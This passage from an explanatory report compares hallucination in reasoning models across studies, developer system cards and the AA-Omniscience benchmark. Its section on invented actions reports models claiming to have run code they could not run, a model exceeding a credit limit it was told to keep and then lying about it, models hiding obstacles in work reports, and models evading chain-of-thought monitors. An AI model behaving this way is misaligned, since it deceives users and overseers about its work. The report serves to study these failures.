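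Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether such facts were already stored in the model. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave 13 models the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. If a model could complete the passage without thinking, they counted the fact as stored. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in both directions, for example where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

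GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored at least 95% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to reliably recall a quarter to a third of them. In models designed to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but that the models couldn't reliably recall without it. It recovered at most about a fifth of the facts that seemed not to be stored, and some of those recovered may have been lucky guesses or facts that the storage test had missed. Thinking helped most with obscure facts. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for stored facts from the least visited pages and by 11 points for those from the most visited.

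Wikipedia is a favorable case because developers almost certainly train models on it. Models would store a much smaller share of obscure facts, such as the dates of minor officials' letters.

### When the model never stored the fact

Suppose we replace Diana in the question with a minor official whose birth date never appeared in the training text. The model can follow the same steps, but it has to make up the birth year. If its arithmetic and its list of prime ministers are correct, the made-up year will be the only flaw in its reasoning, but the answer will still be only as reliable as that year.

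Zhao and colleagues prove that no amount of thinking can get around this. Let A be the true answer, M the trained model and R its final response. Everything the model writes while thinking comes from M, so

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The response can't reveal more about the true answer than the trained model already contained. If there are m equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality then gives

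chance of not answering correctly ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m

For a birthday that was not in the model's training data, the model has no information about the answer (I(A; M) = 0) and there are 365 possible answers (m = 365), so it must fail at least 88% of the time. The bound is loose, since a random guess fails even more often. Repeating the question a thousand times doesn't help, because the proof covers any procedure that uses only the model.

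The proof counts abstentions as failures, so it limits how many right answers longer thinking can add but doesn't show whether the remaining responses will be abstentions or hallucinations.

A search tool removes the limit by bringing in new information. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on 200 questions that require hard-to-find information. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

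### Fourteen models at several settings

The main experiments in the same paper tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several small open models. They used three closed-book tests: SimpleQA, FRAMES and FACTS Parametric, whose questions reflect what people commonly look up. Zhao and colleagues told most of the models to answer only if they were sure, and otherwise to say "I don't know".

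The researchers varied the amount of thinking in whatever way each model allowed. They changed the effort setting on OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini. They set budgets of 256 to 2,048 thinking tokens for the Gemini models and 1,024 to 4,096 for Claude. For the small open models, they added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop thinking, up to 12 times.

Accuracy mostly stayed flat when models thought longer. o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed on any test. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. The two Gemini models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as the thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smallest budgets cut off their thinking midway.

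The share of all SimpleQA questions answered wrongly changed much more. It rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of the small distilled models.

Most of the changes in both directions were switches between abstaining and giving a wrong answer. Of the questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong at high effort but not at low effort, it had abstained on 95.0% at low effort. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini got wrong at low effort but not at high effort, it abstained on 93.1% at high effort and answered 6.9% correctly. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, abstentions made up 88.8%. The researchers didn't rerun the models at an unchanged setting, so some of these switches must be due to chance, but chance can't explain a net rise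 of 25 points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on FRAMES. When its thinking budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the errors that disappeared became right answers. Many FRAMES questions resemble the one about Diana, so the model had facts to reason from when it thought longer.

Zhao and colleagues instead spent the extra computation on separate attempts, having five models answer each question 15 times and taking the most common answer. Wrong answers fell in all five, by about 8 points for GPT-5-mini and 5 for o3-mini, while accuracy again barely changed for most of them. Here too, the reduction came mainly from abstentions. Separate attempts probably had a different effect from longer thinking because each attempt is made independently, while one long chain of thought can keep building on its own guesses.

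### Thinking off and on

Thinking looks much more helpful when compared with no thinking in the same models. The table gives SimpleQA results from Zhao and colleagues with thinking off and at a low setting, or at its normal length for Qwen. Thinking can't be switched off completely in GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but their minimal setting used no reasoning tokens. The abstentions and the last column are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

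| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong among attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 | 55 → 26 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 | 85 → 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 | 70 → 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 | 62 → 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 | 95 → 90 |
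| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 92 → 91 |

GPT-5 was the only model that gave more right answers, gave fewer wrong ones and abstained less with longer thinking. Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell by 47 points because it abstained instead, without any gain in knowledge. GPT-5-mini's right answers rose by 7 points and its abstentions by 35. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained much less with thinking on, and two thirds of the extra answers were wrong. The comparison for Claude Sonnet 4 is less reliable because only its thinking version was instructed to use all its thinking tokens.

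On FRAMES, thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy from 14.6% to 64.9%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers from 10.4% to 15.4%. Thinking therefore did not reduce hallucination on this benchmark as measured by the overall error rate, although few users would prefer the version without thinking.

These results also explain why the studies seem to disagree. Gekhman, Calderon and their colleagues mainly compared thinking with no thinking, and found that thinking produced large gains. Zhao and colleagues found similar gains for most models when they made that comparison, but little further gain when the models thought for longer. A few hundred tokens of thinking may be enough for a model to recall most of the facts it can recall.

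### How a guess hardens

SimpleQA includes a question about the year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, a scientific society for AI. The correct answer is 1993. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b listed several years around 2010, wrote that it was uncertain and abstained. At high effort, it wrote that the year was "maybe" 2005. It then claimed to recall a list of fellows on the society's website with his name under 2005, described itself as "fairly sure", and answered 2005.

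The model had no access to that website, so each apparent check was another guess from the same memory, made with 2005 already in its context. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on a question about a bond set for Jeffrey Epstein in 2006 when it had a small thinking budget. With a larger budget, it wrote that CNN and the New York Times confirmed a figure of $2 million, though it had no search tool and the correct figure was $3,000.

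Checking an answer works better when it can contradict that answer. In the question about Diana, a model that remembers when Macmillan left office can rule him out. But according to research reviewed by Hu and colleagues, reasoning models mostly confirm their answers when they reflect on them and rarely change them.

Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and report that wrong answers came up earlier in long chains of thought. On average, gpt-oss-20b first mentioned its wrong SimpleQA answer 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the high-effort chains were over eight times as long, so 17% of one is probably more text than 46% of a low-effort one. The examples are more persuasive, but they don't show how often a model grows more confident in a guess this way.

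Final answers are also more often wrong when the chain of thought contains a false fact. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains of thought. On the SimpleQA questions, the final answer was right in 41.4% of the chains whose facts were all correct, and in 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On a second test, made from question templates, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of the gap exists because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared chains for the same question, although noise could account for part of it.

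Keeping only reasoning chains with correct facts would have raised accuracy on the SimpleQA questions from 27.9% to 31.3%. But someone or something has to check those facts, and a user with a search tool for that could look up the answer instead.

### Confidence after more thinking

Because the models were told to answer only when sure, the share of their attempts that were wrong shows roughly how far their confidence can be trusted. A little thinking made GPT-5 much more trustworthy by this measure, cutting wrong answers from 55% to 26% of its attempts. High effort undid some of this gain. Wrong answers rose by 9 points while right answers changed little, which implies that roughly a third of its attempts were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash's attempts were wrong about as often with thinking as without.

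Calderon and colleagues found that thinking also made models more consistent. When asked the same question eight times, the models gave the right answer more often. That should make agreement between attempts a better guide to whether an answer is right. But neither study had models state their confidence as a percentage, as Humanity's Last Exam does, so they offer only indirect evidence of whether thinking makes stated confidence more accurate.

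### The highest settings in 2026

AA-Omniscience lists each effort setting separately, so we can make the same comparison for newer models. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy when it introduced version 1.1 in October 2026, so only settings tested on the same version are comparable. In the table, the share of wrong answers is accuracy minus net score, and the last column covers abstentions and partly correct answers. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, and those for Claude Opus 5 come from its earlier one.

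| Model and test version | Effort | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, version 1.1 | High | 77 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, version 1.1 | Xhigh | 78 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, version 1.1 | Max | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5, original version | Xhigh | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, original version | Max | 61 | 24 | 15 |

With more thinking, accuracy rises by a point or two, and any changes in wrong answers and abstentions are small enough to be rounding. On the original version, Jackson and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh. At these settings, more thinking no longer causes the sharp rise in wrong answers that Zhao and colleagues found in several 2025 models, but it adds very few correct answers.

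However, high effort already involves a lot of thinking. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Nova 2.0 Omni* gives the model a general ability score of 43 at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at high and 57 at max. Twelve of the 14 points gained come between low and high effort, a range not compared here, so the number of wrong answers could still change noticeably within it.

The choice of model can matter much more than the top effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that, at max effort, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers to 92% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

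## How hallucination changed between generations in developers' own tests

Gaps as wide as the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also appear in developers' own tests. These tests go back to the first reasoning models, so they can be used to check whether hallucination fell as exam scores rose. At OpenAI, hallucination increased at first. On a test of facts about people, o3 gave about twice as many wrong answers as its predecessor, o1. The large reductions came later, with GPT-5 and GPT-6.

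### More answers from o3, right and wrong

OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini on April 16, 2025, with a joint system card. The card includes results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. The table shows these results beside the GPQA Diamond scores from OpenAI's launch page for the two models. The last column is the share left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

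| Model | GPQA Diamond (%) | PersonQA: right (%) | PersonQA: wrong (%) | PersonQA: neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| o3 | 83 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 81 | 36 | 48 | 16 |

Both new models beat o1 on PhD-level science questions but made up facts about people far more often. A user who chose among the three by exam score would not have chosen o1, which gave the fewest false answers.

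But o3 also gave more right answers than o1. Per hundred questions, it left 29 fewer unanswered, and so got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, writing that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, and that finding the cause would take more research. This explanation fits the numbers but leaves out how often the additional answers were wrong. About a quarter of o1's answers were wrong, compared with 17 of the 29 extra answers in o3's total, or nearly 60%. o1 had probably been declining questions that it would mostly have got wrong.

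This arithmetic is right only if OpenAI counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, as it does on SimpleQA. If it counts them as a share of attempted questions instead, o1 attempted about 56% of the questions and o3 about 88%, so o3 still abstained much less.

The increase in hallucination from o1 to o3 was smaller on SimpleQA. o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong, and o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong, so o3 abstained on virtually none of the questions. o4-mini got 20% right and 79% wrong.

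OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. But size can't be the whole reason, because o3-mini, another small reasoning model, hallucinated on only 14.8% of PersonQA questions when OpenAI released it a few months earlier. Training also affects whether a small model makes up an answer when it doesn't know one.

The results made news, but the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, doubted that they deserved dozens of headlines. He noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA. The lack of detail is a good reason not to read 33% as the chance that o3 is wrong about a person in ordinary use. It is a weaker reason to doubt the comparison with o1, since both models were given the same test.

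*OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025) adds PersonQA hallucination rates for two models without reasoning training, 19% for GPT-4.5 and 30% for GPT-4o. o1 hallucinated less than both and o3 more than both, so the reasoning models were not consistently better or worse than the others. The story also cites a test of document summaries on which o3-mini hallucinated only 0.8% of the time, so hallucination rates are hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

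### GPT-5 and the move to long answers

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it took its main hallucination figures from long answers instead of short ones. It gave the models prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, with web search switched on. In the release chart, the reasoning version of GPT-5 made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of its responses, compared with 22.0% for o3. The share of false claims fell from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

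The chart also covers two models that answer without reasoning first. GPT-4o made a major error in 20.6% of its responses, slightly less often than o3, even though o3 scored much higher on GPQA Diamond. GPT-5's fast version made one in 11.6%, more than twice as often as the reasoning version. Reasoning was therefore associated with fewer errors in the GPT-5 generation but not in the one before it. This suggests that reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement, which fits OpenAI's account that reducing hallucinations was a separate aim of GPT-5's training.

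OpenAI also tested long answers with search switched off. One test, FActScore, asks for biographies, and another, LongFact, asks for detailed answers about concepts and objects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) reports these shares of false claims:

| Test | o3 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 23.5 | 2.8 |
| LongFact, concepts | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| LongFact, objects | 6.8 | 1.2 |

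FActScore comes closest to continuing PersonQA, because both are about people. But FActScore is easier to do well on, because a biography can omit a doubtful birth date. Some of the fall from 23.5% to 2.8% may therefore come from better judgment about what to leave out. That is an improvement for readers, but it doesn't mean the model can now get the omitted facts right.

SimpleQA connects the two generations more directly, and there the gain from o4-mini to GPT-5-thinking-mini came entirely from abstaining.

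### Ups and downs after GPT-5

OpenAI's next reasoning models had more mixed results. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from December 11, 2025, introduced GPT-5.2. Aigazine, a news site, reported the hallucination results, which came from thousands of prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations:

| Model | False claims (%) | Responses with a major error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1 | 7.3 |
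| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8 | 5.8 |

GPT-5.1 made more false claims than GPT-5 and had more responses with a major error, even though OpenAI reported a higher GPQA Diamond score for it (88.1% against 85.7%). GPT-5.2 then improved on both measures. Aigazine describes the improvement as a drop of roughly 30 to 40 percent. GPT-5.2 made 47% fewer false claims than GPT-5.1 and had 34% fewer responses with a major error, but compared with GPT-5 the reductions were only 27% and 21%. A company that compares each model with its immediate predecessor can therefore report a large gain even when part of it only makes up for an earlier loss.

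OpenAI's August and December results give different figures for GPT-5. Its share of false claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, but its share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the model alone is unlikely to explain both shifts. More likely, OpenAI changed the prompts or the grading, or the later responses contained many more claims. The difference between o3's 22.0% in August and GPT-5.2's 5.8% in December therefore shouldn't be read as progress over two generations.

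In 2026 OpenAI moved towards harder prompts and relative figures. When it updated GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, on May 5, it announced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts (AI Tools Verified, 2026). It also announced fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. A 52.5% fall could be from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to just under 1%, a difference that would matter to somebody asking about a drug dose.

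In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) promised better factual reliability and introduced a slider for how much thought goes into each response. The slider makes any improvement in reliability harder to measure, because the model's error rate can differ at each setting.

### Conversations that users had flagged

In the GPT-6 Astra system card of September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors in the flagged conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the error a user had reported. The gains were largest at very low reasoning settings. Later that month, OpenAI found the same pattern when it compared two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

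Gains at the lowest settings matter most in practice because, according to OpenAI, the vast majority of use happens there. They also mean that someone who already ran GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort will probably benefit less from switching to Astra.

The way OpenAI collects these conversations can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two equally reliable models each make an error in 10 out of 100 conversations, and only five of those conversations are the same. On a test made up of the first model's ten failures, the first model could make up to ten errors and the second only five. The second model then appears to have half the error rate, because the test leaves out the other five conversations where it fails. OpenAI drew its examples from users of its "prior models". The more of them came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the more the test is biased against that model. Two GPT-6 models can be compared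 on it more fairly, because neither contributed to the selection.

Users also flag only the errors they notice. They soon notice a wrong opening time, but they may never notice an invented date for a minor official. Astra could therefore have improved a lot on noticeable errors and much less on obscure ones.

OpenAI kept this test in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 26, 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. With GPT-6.2, in November, the change that drew attention was that the model's reports on its own work got worse.

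### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic relies more on net scores and on closed-book questions, which models answer without access to search. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) uses three such tests. One is a set of difficult questions written by Anthropic's staff or contractors. The other two are the public tests AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified, Google's revised version of SimpleQA. Mythos Preview had a higher net score than earlier Claude models on all three, which Anthropic takes as a sign of better calibration.

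A higher net score doesn't by itself show that a model has become less ready to guess. A model with 40 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 30 abstentions has a net score of 10. If it learns 15 of the facts on which it used to abstain, its net score rises to 25, even though it is just as ready to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, so extra knowledge could explain much of its gain.

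In Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 but had a similar net score, 0.57, so roughly half of its additional answers must have been wrong. OpenAI's o3 also answered more questions than o1, and most of its additional answers were wrong. On this evidence, Mythos 5 and 5.1 are about equally useful if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but Mythos 5 is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm.

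Anthropic also changes its tests and discloses the changes. It tests factual knowledge across languages with ECLeKTic, a set of questions that Google built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked each question only in the language of its article. For Mythos Preview, it added the translations, so a model might have to answer in Korean about something it had read only in Hebrew. The later test is harder, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

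The same happened with false premises. Anthropic invents a theory or a piece of research and asks about it twice, once directly ("Does X exist?") and once as if it were real ("How is X typically applied?"). A model counts as dishonest if it denies that the theory exists but then explains its uses, because it seems to have known the theory wasn't real. Earlier models had become so good at this test that Anthropic made the questions substantially harder. Mythos Preview was the most consistent Claude model on the new version.

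More capable models did not consistently score higher on MASK, a public test of whether pressure can make a model state what it believes to be false. Mythos Preview did no better than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic used the public questions rather than the private set, so the high scores may partly reflect the models' familiarity with the questions.

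Google has put more weight on correct answers. Its launch table for Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, listed a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore have got at most about 28% of the questions wrong, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at most about 46%. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have come close to that limit, since it hardly ever abstained when Kalai and colleagues ran it on the original SimpleQA, getting about 71% right and 28% wrong. Both Gemini 3 Pro's progress on this kind of question and the small GPT-5 model's could be described as "fewer hallucinations", but Gemini 3 Pro's came from knowing more, while the small GPT-5 model's came from guessing less.

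### Invented actions, files and tool results

A model can also make false claims about what it has just done. In April 2025 the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of conversations with an early version of o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway. In one case, it said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. When users challenged such claims, the model often made up more details to defend them. Transluce found this behavior more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

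Transluce suggested two explanations that apply specifically to reasoning models. The first is that training rewards correct final answers, but doesn't reward a model for admitting that it can't do a task. The second is that OpenAI's models no longer had access to their chain of thought from earlier turns of a conversation. If a user asks how the model got a number, the model can't see its earlier reasoning and may make up a plausible explanation. Both are hypotheses, since Transluce couldn't retrain o3 to test them.

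Sometimes a model misreports an action it took. In a test by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, which OpenAI describes in the o3 card, a model had 100 computing credits for a job that needed more and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator later asked about this, the model said it had stayed within the original limit, and it made up another reason for its success. Apollo had strongly pushed the model towards its goal, so the case shows that such behavior is possible, but not how common it is.

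On OpenAI's test with missing charts, GPT-5 gave confident answers 9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for o3. This is one of the largest improvements in the record, and it required no new factual knowledge, only recognizing that the image was missing.

Anthropic measures the same weakness, which it calls "input hallucinations", with two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but no suitable tool is connected. In the other, the request refers to something missing, such as an attachment or an earlier conversation that never took place. Anthropic found that earlier models often wrote a fake command and a fake result. Mythos Preview consistently wrote that it had no such tool and offered an alternative, such as a command that users could run themselves. It had the lowest hallucination rate of the Claude models in both sets. Anthropic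 warns that the results exaggerate the weakness of Opus 4.6, because it picked prompts on which that model tended to hallucinate. The same caution would apply to OpenAI's flagged conversations.

According to the card, Anthropic also checked whether a model told the user when it had done something destructive, such as deleting files. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the final version of Mythos Preview never took a seriously destructive action without fully disclosing it.

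OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra include two on false reports. In one, the model gets a task that normally needs a web search, but the search tool is broken, and the tester checks whether the final message discloses the failure. In the other, the tester looks for misleading statements after coding tasks, such as claims that the model checked something or is still working in the background. OpenAI found that, at maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra on the first test and four times as often on the second.

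GPT-6 Sol seems to have done even better. GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol on the first test and nearly 8 times as often on the second. But OpenAI slightly changed both tests between the two releases, so these ratios don't show that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the three models, improved less, by a factor of about three over GPT-5.6 Luna on each test.

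OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to provoke false reports and ran these tests without the standard instructions that discourage them in its products. ChatGPT users should therefore see fewer false reports than OpenAI found in the tests.

The improvement didn't fully last. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, includes a test called Blocker Deception, which seems to have replaced the coding test and had already appeared in OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). According to OpenAI's summary of the new card, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An obstacle might be a missing file that kept the model from finishing. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2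 Astra and Sol* that new instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

The technology site The New Stack reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen (2026) repeats the claim in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* but warns that the headline doesn't name the comparison model. If it is GPT-6 Astra, the increase probably undoes only part of the gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, though even that is uncertain because the test changed.

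An omission can mislead readers without being a hallucination. A report that describes the finished parts of a job but doesn't mention a missing file will lead its reader to believe the job is complete. Every sentence in it may be true, so counting false claims wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Twelve comparisons on eleven tests

The table brings together the main comparisons. A dash means that the search setting wasn't reported with the result.

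| Models | Test | Search | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 → o3 | PersonQA | Off | Wrong answers | 16% → 33% |
| o3-mini → o4-mini | PersonQA | Off | Wrong answers | 14.8% → 48% |
| o3 → GPT-5 (reasoning) | Real ChatGPT prompts | On | Responses with a major error | 22.0% → 4.8% |
| o3 → GPT-5 | FActScore | Off | False claims | 23.5% → 2.8% |
| o3 → GPT-5 | Charts removed from questions | – | Confident answers | 86.7% → 9% |
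| GPT-5 → 5.1 → 5.2 Thinking | Prompts resembling ChatGPT use | – | Responses with a major error | 7.3% → 8.8% → 5.8% |
| GPT-5.3 → 5.5 Instant | High-stakes prompts | – | False claims | 52.5% fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Conversations flagged by users | – | Responses with an error | Substantially fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Broken search tool | Broken | Fault not mentioned | Down to a tenth |
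| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | Coding tasks | – | Misleading reports | Down to a quarter |
| Mythos 5 → Mythos 5.1 | Closed-book questions | Off | Net score | Similar, 0.57 for 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | SimpleQA Verified | Off | Right answers | 54.5% → 72.1% |

Each row compares models on one test, and error rates fall in most of the rows that measure them. Comparing figures from different rows is much riskier because the test conditions vary. For example, o3's 33% and GPT-5's 4.8% were measured with different kinds of question, answer lengths, access to search and definitions of an error.

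Exam scores are poor predictors of the size or even the direction of these changes. GPQA Diamond scores rose from o1 to o3 and from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and errors rose too. OpenAI reports that from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the GPQA Diamond score rose only from 94.6% to 96.0%, while misleading reports about coding work fell by three quarters. The score had almost no room left to rise, and the exam doesn't test whether a model reports its coding work accurately.

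Developers have good reasons to replace their tests. Once nearly every model passes a test, it can no longer measure progress, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its new false-premise questions. Prompts that current models fail are also the most useful for improving the next model. But developers choose which tests to run, when to retire them and which results to put on the launch page. A developer could drop a test on which its new model did badly, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. OpenAI did publish the bad results for o3 and GPT-6.2 itself, though it didn't have to.

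Private questions have the advantage that other companies can't train on them and their answers don't circulate on the web. But the developer who owns them could still train on similar questions, and nobody outside can check the answer key. Results also vary for nominally the same model. OpenAI's figures for o4-mini on SimpleQA were 79% wrong in April 2025, 75% in August and about 77% in the later rerun for *Nature*. A gap of three or four points between two models could come from the same sort of variation, so small differences deserve little trust.

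A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI looked into this by replaying about 50,000 coding tasks from its staff's use of Codex, with GPT-6 Sol in place of the original model. GPT-6 Sol had minor problems in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Deception and concealed uncertainty, which count as minor problems, were among the categories that fell most. Because the tasks came from everyday work, the result is better evidence about normal use than a test designed to provoke dishonesty.

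Even so, GPT-6 Sol's chain of thought showed signs of suspecting a test in 4.8% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra's in 8.8%, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. OpenAI then excluded every task in which any model's chain of thought showed such signs. GPT-6 Sol still had 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same reduction as before. This suggests that written suspicions explain little of the reduction, but the check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down. According to the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests, so the same check would be less reliable for the newer model.

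## What independent closed-book tests show across models

Developers choose their own tests and often change them, so their results rarely allow a fair comparison between companies. Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, has put the same questions to every model it tests since November 2025 with AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test that had results for more than 200 models and settings by early 2026. On this test, more capable models clearly answer more questions correctly. Whether they also hallucinate less depends on which models one compares and how one counts hallucinations.

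### Six thousand hard questions

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields because people increasingly use language models in them and because they account for 44% of US wages. The questions are therefore closer to what a professional might look up than to general trivia.

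GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or depended on one text. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a 2020 Privy Council case, and it discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. They acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions may favor models from the same family.

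Because of this selection, the results don't measure how often models make errors in everyday use. At launch, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones on these questions, which were meant for experts.

The models have no search tool and must reply with only the answer or admit that they don't know. Another model grades the replies quite strictly. If a question asks for a version of the NumPy software library and the answer is 1.5.0, a reply of "1.5" counts as incorrect. Some of the replies counted as hallucinations are therefore incomplete rather than invented. Chance has little effect with so many questions, and when Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models, the net scores barely changed.

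In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version than they did on the old one, so scores from before October can't be compared with later ones.

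Even scores on the original version aren't perfectly comparable with each other, because Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a new grading model in August. It reported that most models moved by less than a point on its general capability index, but hallucination rates may have moved more. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put its hallucination rate at 50%. After the switch, Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard gave the same model 61% accuracy and a net score of 37, which works out to wrong answers on 24% of all questions and a hallucination rate of about 62%. The new grader probably explains at least part of the gap, so a difference of a few points between models graded months apart means little.

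### The leaders from November 2025 to December 2026

The table lists the best model on each measure at five dates. Artificial Analysis defines its hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly.

| Date and test version | Highest accuracy | Highest net score | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, original | GPT-5 and Grok 4, 39% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
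| Spring 2026, original | GPT-5.5, 57% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| August 2026, original | Claude Fable 5, 65% | Claude Fable 5, 43 | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| September 2026, original | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
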